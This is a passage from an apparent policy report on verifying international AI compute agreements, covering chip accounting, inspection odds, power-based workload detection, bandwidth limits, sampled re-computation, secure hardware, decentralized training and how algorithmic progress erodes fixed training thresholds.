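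How much 50,000 chips matter depends on the limit the parties have chosen. Together, the chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours and 10²⁷ in under eight months. A single site of that size would be visible to satellites, so a careful violator would divide the chips among, say, 50 sites with 1,000 each. Like the clusters that escape the first count, each site could soon exceed 10²⁴ FLOP but not 10²⁷. A ledger with this error rate is therefore too inaccurate to enforce the lower limit, but could work fairly well for the higher one unless the violator learned to train one model across many sites.

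To keep the hidden stock below 1,000 chips, the inspectorate could lose track of no more than 200 of the 10 million chips each year, or 0.002%. That seems out of reach for a new inspectorate that has to follow millions of movements a year, at least until chips can reliably report their own location. A designer who wants a very low training limit should probably plan for some hidden sites of 1,000 chips.

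Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for chips that might escape the first count, on the order of a million, is 20 times the hidden stock in this example. But chips missed by the first count will wear out, and most may be useless within a decade, while chips will keep going missing from the ledger for as long as the agreement lasts. By the second decade, nearly all the hidden chips in the world would be ones that inspectors had once counted.

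Inspectors could not investigate 10,000 missing chips one by one, so they would have to look for patterns. One missing chip at each of 500 sites suggests careless paperwork, but 500 missing from a single operator suggests something worse. Inspectors should also add up losses across years, as the IAEA does in its accounts. A site with 10,000 chips that loses ten a year loses only 0.1% annually, but after five years it has lost 50 chips, three times as many as the draft lets anyone keep together without monitoring.

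## Checking how much training compute a facility has used

Suppose an agreement covers 200 designated facilities, and inspectors make 20 surprise visits a year to randomly chosen sites. If an operator breaks the rules at one site for five years, the inspectors have about a 41% chance of visiting that site in that time. If the violation is a single 90-day training run, they have about a 2.4% chance of visiting during it.

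The five-year figure assumes that the inspectors go to 20 different sites each year. The operator then has a 180/200, or 0.9, chance of avoiding a visit in any one year and a 0.9⁵, or 0.59, chance of avoiding one for five years, so the chance of at least one visit is 41%. During a 90-day run, the inspectors make 20 × 90/365 ≈ 4.9 visits. If each visit has an independent 1-in-200 chance of going to the right site, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (199/200)^4.9, or 2.4%. Swapping the two assumptions makes little difference, since independent visits would give 39% over five years and visits to different sites would give 2.5% over 90 days.

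Inspectors could visit more often, but they would need about 1,860 random visits a year for a 90% chance of catching the 90-day run. That is more than half the number of verification activities the IAEA carries out worldwide each year. Even then, they would have only a 3% chance of arriving during a 1.2-day run. On the draft treaty's assumptions, 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

All these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a visitor would recognize a violation on sight. A rack being used to train a forbidden model looks much like one being used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors can count chips and check their instruments during visits, but evidence of how the chips are used has to come from the instruments.

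### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart describe a general approach called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors check whether it is accurate. The operator must then show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) are too few for a violation.

Under the draft treaty's assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 280 million. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP at that site over a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.03% of the chip-hours. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, they could leave 32% unexplained. A state with ten such sites might combine unexplained chip-hours from all of them, so the tolerance at each site would be about a tenth of these figures.

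Few instruments are accurate to within 0.03%, but many are accurate to within 32%, so the training limit largely determines which of the following methods are worth installing.

| Method | What it can establish | What inspectors learn | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors | A ceiling on hidden work, or an alarm when work differs from the declaration | The load over time | Laboratory tests on single chips |
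| Limits on links | That separate groups of chips cannot easily train one model together | Wiring and traffic volumes | Needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Partial re-running | That declared jobs gave the declared results | Pass or fail, if the re-running is confidential | Prototype for inference, research for training |
| Weight snapshots | That a declared training run went as described | Pass or fail, on the same condition | Unsolved problems with forged records |
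| Secure hardware | Which code a chip ran | Signed statements from the chip | On sale, but not safe against a hostile state |
| Jointly trusted data center | Nothing alone, but it keeps re-running confidential | Only the agreed answers | Design stage |

### What power can reveal

A meter on the power cable seems an obvious way to measure compute, because every operation uses energy. Inspectors can add one to an existing data center, and it does not depend on any chip or software the operator controls.

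Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tightly such a meter limits hidden work, using measurements on NVIDIA A100s, an older AI chip. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the number format. An operator can therefore do its declared work cheaply, spend the energy it saved on hidden work, and still show an honest-looking total. The bound is

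hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Suppose inspectors have already confirmed that the declared work used a common 16-bit format. Each declared operation still costs anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden one may cost only 0.51. The worst case arises when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. As a share of that capacity, the bound is then

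0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16,

where 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power an idle chip draws. In other words, the meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chip could do in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) This is a ceiling that no real schedule may reach, but Kimpson and colleagues did hide 41% in a laboratory demonstration.

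Inspectors can lower the ceiling to 34% by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy themselves, but only if they know the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran. No method of observing that speed is ready for use, and if they don't know the speed, the ceiling stays near 100%. With further assumptions about what the hidden work looks like and how much power the chip draws for things other than computing, the ceiling falls to 5.9%.

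Kimpson and colleagues do not extend their result from one chip to a whole site. If the 5.9% figure held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days but would need more than five years to reach 10²⁷. Energy totals therefore seem useless for enforcing the 10²⁴ limit, and would seem useful for the 10²⁷ limit only if somebody solves the clock problem.

Inspectors may learn more from **the pattern of the electrical load** than from the total. Training repeats the same cycle of steps, which produces a repeating pattern in the current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 GPU, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The paper's detector was fitted only to recordings of permitted activity (reading prompts, generating text and idling) and flagged anything else,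 so it needed no examples of cheating.

It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The results are impressive, but the model had only 168 million parameters (the numbers that training sets), and nobody tuned the disguises to beat this detector. The false alarm rate is also hard to judge from one alarm. If the same rate held for every chip at a 10,000-chip site, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, but Kimpson did not test a group of chips.

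The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's own chips. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, the detector raises alarms almost constantly, so they will notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without anything alerting the inspectors. Inspectors can test the detector with a job they know to be training, but in Kimpson's experiments a detector could pass this test and still miss a disguised run. He recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several sessions. A detector built from a single session flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

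Earlier detectors instead learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that one by Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of model, and that one by Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using readings from the chips. When training was disguised in one way that was new to the detectors, detection fell to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp's and to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a second test that restored detection to at least 98%. This fix is encouraging, but a state planning a violation would keep its disguise secret.

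### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors can make large-scale training harder by limiting the speed of links between groups of chips, rather than by observing what the chips do. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange updates roughly as large as the model itself, while chips that serve customers mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside just fast enough for text.

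For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, a full update is one terabyte and takes 28 hours to send over a link of 10 megabytes per second. The same link could carry more than a million words of text every second. Inspectors would need to see the cables and guard the equipment that limits the bandwidth, but they would not need to read code or data.

Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising and think minor changes to existing technology would suffice. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If they compressed the update a hundredfold, the link could carry it in 17 minutes, and groups that exchanged updates only every few hours might train together fairly well. Nobody can be sure how much such methods would slow a frontier run, so inspectors should not treat a link limit as a fixed reduction in training capacity.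 Video also needs much more bandwidth than text, so an operator with video customers would ask for a looser limit.

The size of each group matters even if the link limits work. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, 128 H100s working alone would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months but would need 250 years to reach 10²⁷. Link limits therefore suit the higher training limit. To enforce the lower one, negotiators would have to shrink the groups to about 16 chips, which would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But 16 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so a trillion-parameter model would barely fit, and the operator could serve customers only slowly.

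### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector can check an operator's claims about a job by rerunning part of it. The procedure has five steps.

1. The operator logs each job, including its code, data and settings, and immediately sends the inspecting body a cryptographic fingerprint of the log.
2. Devices on the data center's cables, called network taps, make their own fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves.
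3. Some time later, the inspectors choose a few pieces of work at random.
4. The operator brings the original records for those pieces into a secure room, where a computer checks that they match the fingerprints.
5. The computer repeats the work and compares the results. Only the verdict leaves the room.

The operator has to commit itself before it knows which pieces the inspectors will choose, so it cannot invent an innocent explanation afterwards.

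Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. If inspectors check *n* randomly chosen pieces and all of them pass, they can be 95% confident that the share of false pieces is below roughly 3/*n*. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a complete verification system, calculates that 1,000 clean checks lower this bound to 0.3% and 10,000 lower it to 0.03%. Enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at a site of 100,000 chips requires the 0.03% bound.

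Suppose each piece is one hour's work by a server with eight chips. Ten thousand pieces then come to 80,000 chip-hours, which is about what nine chips do in a year. Even if the secure computer were ten times less efficient, it would need fewer than 100 chips to check a site with 100,000 chips. No other method described here is nearly as precise.

The calculation depends on two demanding conditions: every false piece in the sample must fail the check, and inspectors must draw the sample from all chip-hours, including those the operator says were idle. If they sample only declared jobs, they learn nothing about undeclared work, even from 10,000 clean checks. Inspectors must therefore combine re-running with other evidence about idle time, such as power readings.

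Repeating a computation exactly is also difficult. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in varying order, and rounding differs slightly with the order, so two runs can give different results even when the operator is honest. The operator has to record enough detail to reproduce the order. At a May 2026 workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes this problem for inference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from FAR.AI, which co-hosted the event. Inspectors could instead tolerate small differences, but an operator could then hide information in them.

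A software fault or a stray bit flip could produce the same mismatch as a violation, so inspectors cannot tell from a failed check alone whether anyone cheated. Excusing every mismatch would stop the checks from deterring anyone, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends testing the system for typical faults beforehand and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that must end in a finding of error or malice.

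### Snapshots of a training run

A training run is hard to check by sampling because each step starts from the weights (the model's parameters) that the previous step produced. To make sampling possible, the operator can save a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals and send inspectors a fingerprint of each one. Inspectors then pick two successive snapshots, repeat the training from the earlier one with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later one.

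A match is good evidence that this part of the run happened as described, and inspectors can count the operations while they repeat it. The operator keeps the weights and has to reveal them only inside the secure room. Storing the snapshots is inconvenient but feasible. At two bytes per parameter, a thousand snapshots of a trillion-parameter model take up two petabytes, and the operator would also have to save the working data needed to resume training exactly.

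Baker and colleagues list recognizing code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an important unsolved problem. A match also proves only that the declared run took place, because a second, undeclared run on the same chips would not show up in the first run's snapshots.

Snapshots of the chips' memory at unexpected times would help inspectors detect hidden training. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each chip that could save the contents of its memory for comparison with the declared job. If hidden training took up 1% of a site's chip-hours and inspectors examined 300 snapshots, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that did not match the declared job, provided that they recognized the mismatch.

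### Watching what leaves the building

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose another use for network taps. They would place taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world, with the goal of making it infeasible to smuggle out the results of undeclared work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to measure how much hidden information an output could carry. Inspectors pick an output at random and test how well a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can contain.

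This changes what inspectors verify. An operator could still do a forbidden run, but the finished model would be unable to leave the building, and any answers it gave would have to pass the same taps. That may be nearly as good as preventing the run if the agreement is about dangerous uses of AI, but it is clearly worse for a long-term limit on training compute, because a state that later expelled the inspectors would already have the model.

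Regular memory wipes could close this gap, because a training run has to keep its partly trained model from one day to the next. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes how an operator can prove a wipe to inspectors who do not trust its hardware. The inspectors send enough random numbers to fill the entire memory, then ask for them back. If the machine returns them all correctly, it had no space left for anything else. The wipe is meant to take minutes, but a first test by the company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours per rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* estimates that wiping would take tens of minutes for a group's working memory and hours for its storage drives, so keeping the drives outside the racks might solve much of the problem.

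Both the taps and the wipes fail if data can leave by another route, such as radio emissions or the power line. Inspectors would also need shielding and filters, and would have to guard the cables permanently.

### Chips that report on their own work

A chip could in principle sign a statement of which code it ran. Some recent AI chips already offer a version of this, called confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a job and certifies which software runs it. Companies use it to protect data from the machine's owner.

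An arms control inspector faces a more capable opponent. The signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages its secret keys, and China would have good reason to doubt an American chip that reported on an American data center. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current versions offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and do not suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method, but states might have to replace insecure chips first.

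An alternative, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor can inspect memory or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

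The difficulty is convincing two rival governments to trust the guard itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that researchers have built hidden flaws into chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Nuclear inspectors have sought mutually trusted electronics for three decades but have achieved them only in extremely simple devices. That record suggests that building a FlexHEG both Washington and Beijing trust will take much longer than building one that merely works.

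### Where to do the confidential checks

Re-running the work requires a sufficiently powerful computer that the operator is sure will not leak secrets. The usual proposal is a data center that both sides have inspected and guard together, and perhaps built together. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* offers a way to verify compute without chips that both sides trust, and *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, likewise sets out a system that states could fit to existing data centers quickly. Under this plan, each side brings its own computers into a sealed room at the operator's site. Both sets of computers check the same records, and the verdict counts only if they agree. Simple optical splitters send the operator a copy of every outgoing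 message, so the operator can confirm that it contains only the agreed verdict. Both sides would still need to inspect the splitters and cables, but these have no software and so offer far fewer places to hide a way to cheat.

Comparing the outputs of two untrusted computers seems more practical than certifying that one can be trusted. The two must not share a flaw that one of the parties or a third country could exploit, so they should come from different suppliers. The room must also be able to run large jobs. A suggestion in the working draft is to use ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation and hide the expected answer from them, so that a compromised chip could not copy it.

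**Zero-knowledge proofs** may eventually replace the room. They let an operator prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data it used. Existing systems take about 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, but proving only a random sample of answers may make this practical. According to the working draft, 100 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If every proof succeeded that day, there would be 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of answers were false. A model 100 times larger would, by the draft's estimate, need ten times as many chips to make the proofs.

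These figures are for inference. At the May meeting, two research groups discussed extending the proofs to the amount of computation used in training, but the organizers listed evidence of training compute as a direction for future research.

### How long the methods would take to build

Three reports that circulated in 2025 reached similar conclusions but differed in tone. Scher and Thiergart, in a report dated November 2024, think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Because the technology is immature, they assume generous physical access and strong political will. They consider it difficult overall to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run.

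Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, any of which could be enough if states implemented it fully. Three rely on hardware and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services). The people-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. States could probably circumvent the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues don't say when that might happen.

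Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the most specific timeline. They think states could verify rules on data centers within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special-purpose verification hardware in each data center and a mutually verified data center for confidential calculations.

The reports' optimism applies mainly to large violations. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months provide 2.9 million chip-hours, ten times what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP requires. A government that accepted all their conclusions still could not enforce the draft treaty's limit.

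The 2026 tests provide new evidence on some of these judgments. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work from power readings would be difficult, but thought it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code. Kimpson's detector, which was fitted to known work on the chip it later monitored, supports this on a small scale. The results on energy totals are more discouraging. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wrote in 2025 that the amount of compute and its division between training and inference could be verified "today or in the near future". On present evidence, this cannot be done today if the operator is a determined state.

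A few years still seems a fair estimate for a limit near 10²⁷ FLOP, where link limits, current sensors and modest sampling could reinforce one another, but it is probably too short for 10²⁴ FLOP. At that lower limit, inspectors would have to check only a small sample, but they would need reliable records of nearly every chip-hour, including idle time, to draw it from, and they would have to detect almost every forgery in it. The estimates also start from the beginning of a serious effort, which in 2026 consisted mostly of research groups, small grants and a few companies hiring engineers.

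Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could station inspectors permanently at the largest sites and let them read job records and code. This would require no new technology, but it would expose most of what operators want to protect, and few governments would accept it at their most sensitive sites.

### Switching the chips off

The draft treaty's fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot vouch for, which is much easier to check than how chips are being used. A site without power cannot compute at all, but power readings at a working site are ambiguous because nobody knows how many operations the chips performed per joule.

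Suppose a switched-off site still draws 10 kilowatts for lights, alarms and cameras. Even if the owner diverted all of it to the chips, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about four years. Such a run needs about 360 megawatt-hours, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. More efficient chips will shorten the time, so inspectors should keep the power allowance for switched-off sites small.

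Inspectors should insist that unused chips be switched off rather than left idle. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had done before. Across 100,000 chips, that difference is 3.3 megawatts, enough to run about 2,500 H100s. The owner of a supposedly idle site could therefore hide a good deal of work within the normal variation in idle power.

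Inspectors would rely mostly on the seals, alarms and outside meter they use at any powered-off site. They would also have to search for a second power supply, such as a generator or large batteries, because the meter on the main cable would not register it. Occasional visits are more useful here than at a working site, since anyone can see whether a rack has power.

The parties should decide in advance how much unexplained use triggers a switch-off. If they wait to judge whether assurance is "enough", the chips will keep running while they argue. A site of 100,000 H100s needs about 117 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so an agreement with that limit could safely give the owner a week to explain a discrepancy. The same site needs only three hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too short for a useful grace period, so under that limit inspectors would have to approve the checks before a large site starts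 work.

The fallback is expensive for the owner. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, so if they last five years, each idle day wastes about $1.7 million. This cost gives the owner an incentive to accept better monitoring, but it also gives a rival government an incentive to declare itself unsatisfied. The rule will be fair only if it specifies what evidence the owner must provide to switch the chips on again.

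## Keeping the checks valid as chips, algorithms and staff change

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a kiloton still measures the same amount of energy. A FLOP is also a fixed unit, but each year developers get a more capable model out of 10²⁴ FLOP.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sets two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need clusters large enough for inspectors to monitor, and any model a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions.

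### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves those below 10²² FLOP unmonitored. Suppose that a model needs exactly 10²⁴ FLOP on the day the treaty takes effect. Once better algorithms have cut that to 10²², anyone with 16 H100s can train an equally capable model in about a week without telling anybody. The wait is

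years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly fall in the compute needed).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ becomes 10²² | H100s needed after three years to match 16 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold | 20 | 8 |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 4.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 0.07 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | Less than 0.001 |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues set their two levels at 10²⁷ and 10²⁵ FLOP. These levels are also a hundredfold apart, so the same timetable applies.

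Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given model about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even the lowest is far above the 1.26-fold a year that a 20-year commitment could tolerate.

DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, was near the state of the art in August 2025. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, developers could match it with a permitted run after one year and with an unmonitored run after 5.2 years. If it improves sixfold a year, the unmonitored run would be possible after 3.2 years. Whether this matters depends on how dangerous such a model is. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, to leave room for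 better algorithms.

The estimates vary partly because researchers measure progress in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tracks both the fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability and the rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute. Its data contain too few starting models of different sizes to show whether small training runs gain as much from new algorithms as large ones do. If small runs gain less, small undeclared clusters will become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests.

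A compute agreement might itself slow the decline in the compute needed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to develop new algorithms, and that some of these involve training large models. The historical rates come from years when researchers could run such experiments freely. But those rates are averages, which hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Negotiators should therefore not assume that the decline will be steady enough to give them several years' warning.

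### More capable chips and shorter numbers

Faster chips make a training run's operations cheaper and easier to hide, though the run still needs the same number of them. Suppose chips deliver twice as much computing per watt every two years. After six years, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw 1.25 megawatts instead of 10, and a site just large enough for satellites to find would hold 80,000.

If the price of computing halved every two years, capacity equal to 16 H100s would cost about $60,000 after six years, down from $500,000 in 2025. The inspectorate would then have to deal with many more owners of clusters above the draft's limit, most of them harmless.

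Shorter number formats can let a cluster perform more training operations than its official size suggests. The draft measures a cluster's size by multiplying its operations per second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as another does on 8-bit numbers therefore counts as the same number of H100s. But the draft counts every operation in a training run equally, regardless of number length. The estimate that 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP assumes 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, a cluster of the same official size could get there in one year. Each 4-bit operation may contribute less to the model, so the technical body would have to measure the difference before changing the conversion.

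### Training across many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over their own data centers from communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies are easier to monitor. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. All of those sites would be large enough to declare. Inspectors would still have to count operations per training run rather than per building, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP split equally among twelve sites uses only about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each.

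Small sites can train a large model together. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest community training run up to March 2026. Unvetted participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the draft's limit.

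The participants used ordinary internet connections, so they had to keep the amount of data they exchanged very small. Each trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before exchanging updates. It divided most of each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant kept a record of what it had left out and could send this later.

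With the same compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes. A link of 10 megabytes per second, which is too slow for ordinary training, could carry it in 46 minutes. Covenant-72B's results therefore weaken the case for relying on link limits, although nobody has shown that the method works as well at that size.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, and their model did slightly worse on some other tests.

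Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest internet-based training runs at about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. The internet-based runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for conventional runs, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade. For a treaty with a fixed compute limit, their size relative to that limit matters more. If internet-based runs kept growing twentyfold a year from the size of Covenant-72B, they would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months and 10²⁷ in two and a half years.

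Growth may stop before then because participants have to supply the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a network with the peak capacity of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is twenty times the draft's limit but a fiftieth of 10²⁷. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10²⁷.

Inspectors could easily find a project like Covenant-72B, which recruited openly, coordinated its participants on a public blockchain and passed updates through a commercial storage service. It also expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, which is just above the draft's limit for undeclared clusters. A state that wanted to hide a run would use smaller clusters and its own cables.

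One hundred hidden clusters of 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, but splitting training across sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and calculates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same performance. On that trend, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much, so they could match a single-site run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days.

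The draft already forbids owners from linking small clusters to evade the rules, but inspectors would have to detect the links. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, though a competent state might disguise them. An agreement could also lower the size or memory allowed in an undeclared cluster. A lower memory limit would make it harder to hold a large model at each site, but it would also require owners to register more harmless machines.

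### Compute spent after the main training run

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to improve models. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to the better answers. Generating the attempts involves the same kind of computation as serving customers, and can use most of the compute. Epoch AI describes an internet-based project, INTELLECT-2, in which the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

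The draft counts reinforcement learning as training but does not specify whether the total includes operations used to generate attempts on other machines. If it excluded them, a developer could report 10²³ FLOP for a process that used 5 × 10²³. The parties should count these operations too. They would also have to check where the outputs go when a site claims to be serving customers, because a site that generates attempts for a model elsewhere may never run anything that resembles ordinary training.

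Older models create another loophole. For models that predate the agreement, the draft forbids further training above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to new tasks) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that is less than 4 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft would permit with approval.

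Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, or let a finished model work longer on each problem. The second needs no further training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, but prefers to revise it because compute is at least measurable before training.

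Hooker's objection seems decisive against relying on a single compute threshold for decades, but it is less persuasive against using compute to decide which sites to watch. Barnett notes that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a great many chips to work on a problem, it may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. If a few chips are enough, inspectors have to monitor very small sites too, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful.

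### Methods that need few AI chips

A new approach to AI might not need large numbers of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection. They also observe that people learn from much less data than current models do. This suggests that far more efficient methods are possible, but it doesn't help predict when anyone will develop them.

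The draft defines AI broadly so that developers cannot escape the definition by abandoning today's methods. This makes a dangerous new method illegal, but it does not help inspectors find a training run on ordinary office computers. If dangerous AI could be trained that way, revising the compute threshold would do little, and the parties would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

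### When the monitoring equipment ages

An agreement may require chips with built-in monitoring features before most chips have them. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years. They add perhaps four years before new secure chips are available, or one to two if engineers can retrofit existing ones. If development has not begun, the whole process would take six to nine years with new chips or three to seven with retrofits.

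Old chips will also remain in use after secure ones go on sale. If owners replace a fifth of their chips each year, only 40% of the fleet will have the new feature after two years. In the meantime, inspectors will need separate procedures for each generation. They will face the same delay if someone discovers a flaw that no software update can fix.

If the flaw affected most of a country's data centers, the draft's switch-off rule would apply to all of them, giving the government a strong reason to deny that the flaw mattered. Parties should therefore approve a second, independent method before they rely on the first. If the first failed, an inspecting body could then use external power sensors or stationed inspectors for a limited time.

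A new chip can also invalidate checks that do not depend on built-in features. With Kimpson's power detector, for example, inspectors would have to witness fresh recordings for each new chip and each new kind of permitted work. The agreement should require new chips to run under the old monitoring until inspectors have tested the new monitoring.

Seals and sensors will fail even if nobody tampers with them. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. If 1% of the seals failed each year, inspectors would face four or five failures a week. They could not treat each one as an attempted breach, but they would have to investigate it, because an operator might tamper with a seal and call it an accident.

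An outside power meter can settle some of these cases, as at powered-off sites. Inspectors should also replace old sensors a few at a time and run old and new ones side by side, so that one continuous record covers the change. Replacing every camera at a site at once could leave a gap in the record that an operator could exploit.

### Keys, fingerprints and old records

Cameras and sensors sign their data with secret keys so inspectors can tell whether the data are authentic. Anyone who steals a key can sign false data. Inspectors may not know when a key was stolen, which casts doubt on everything the device has sent.

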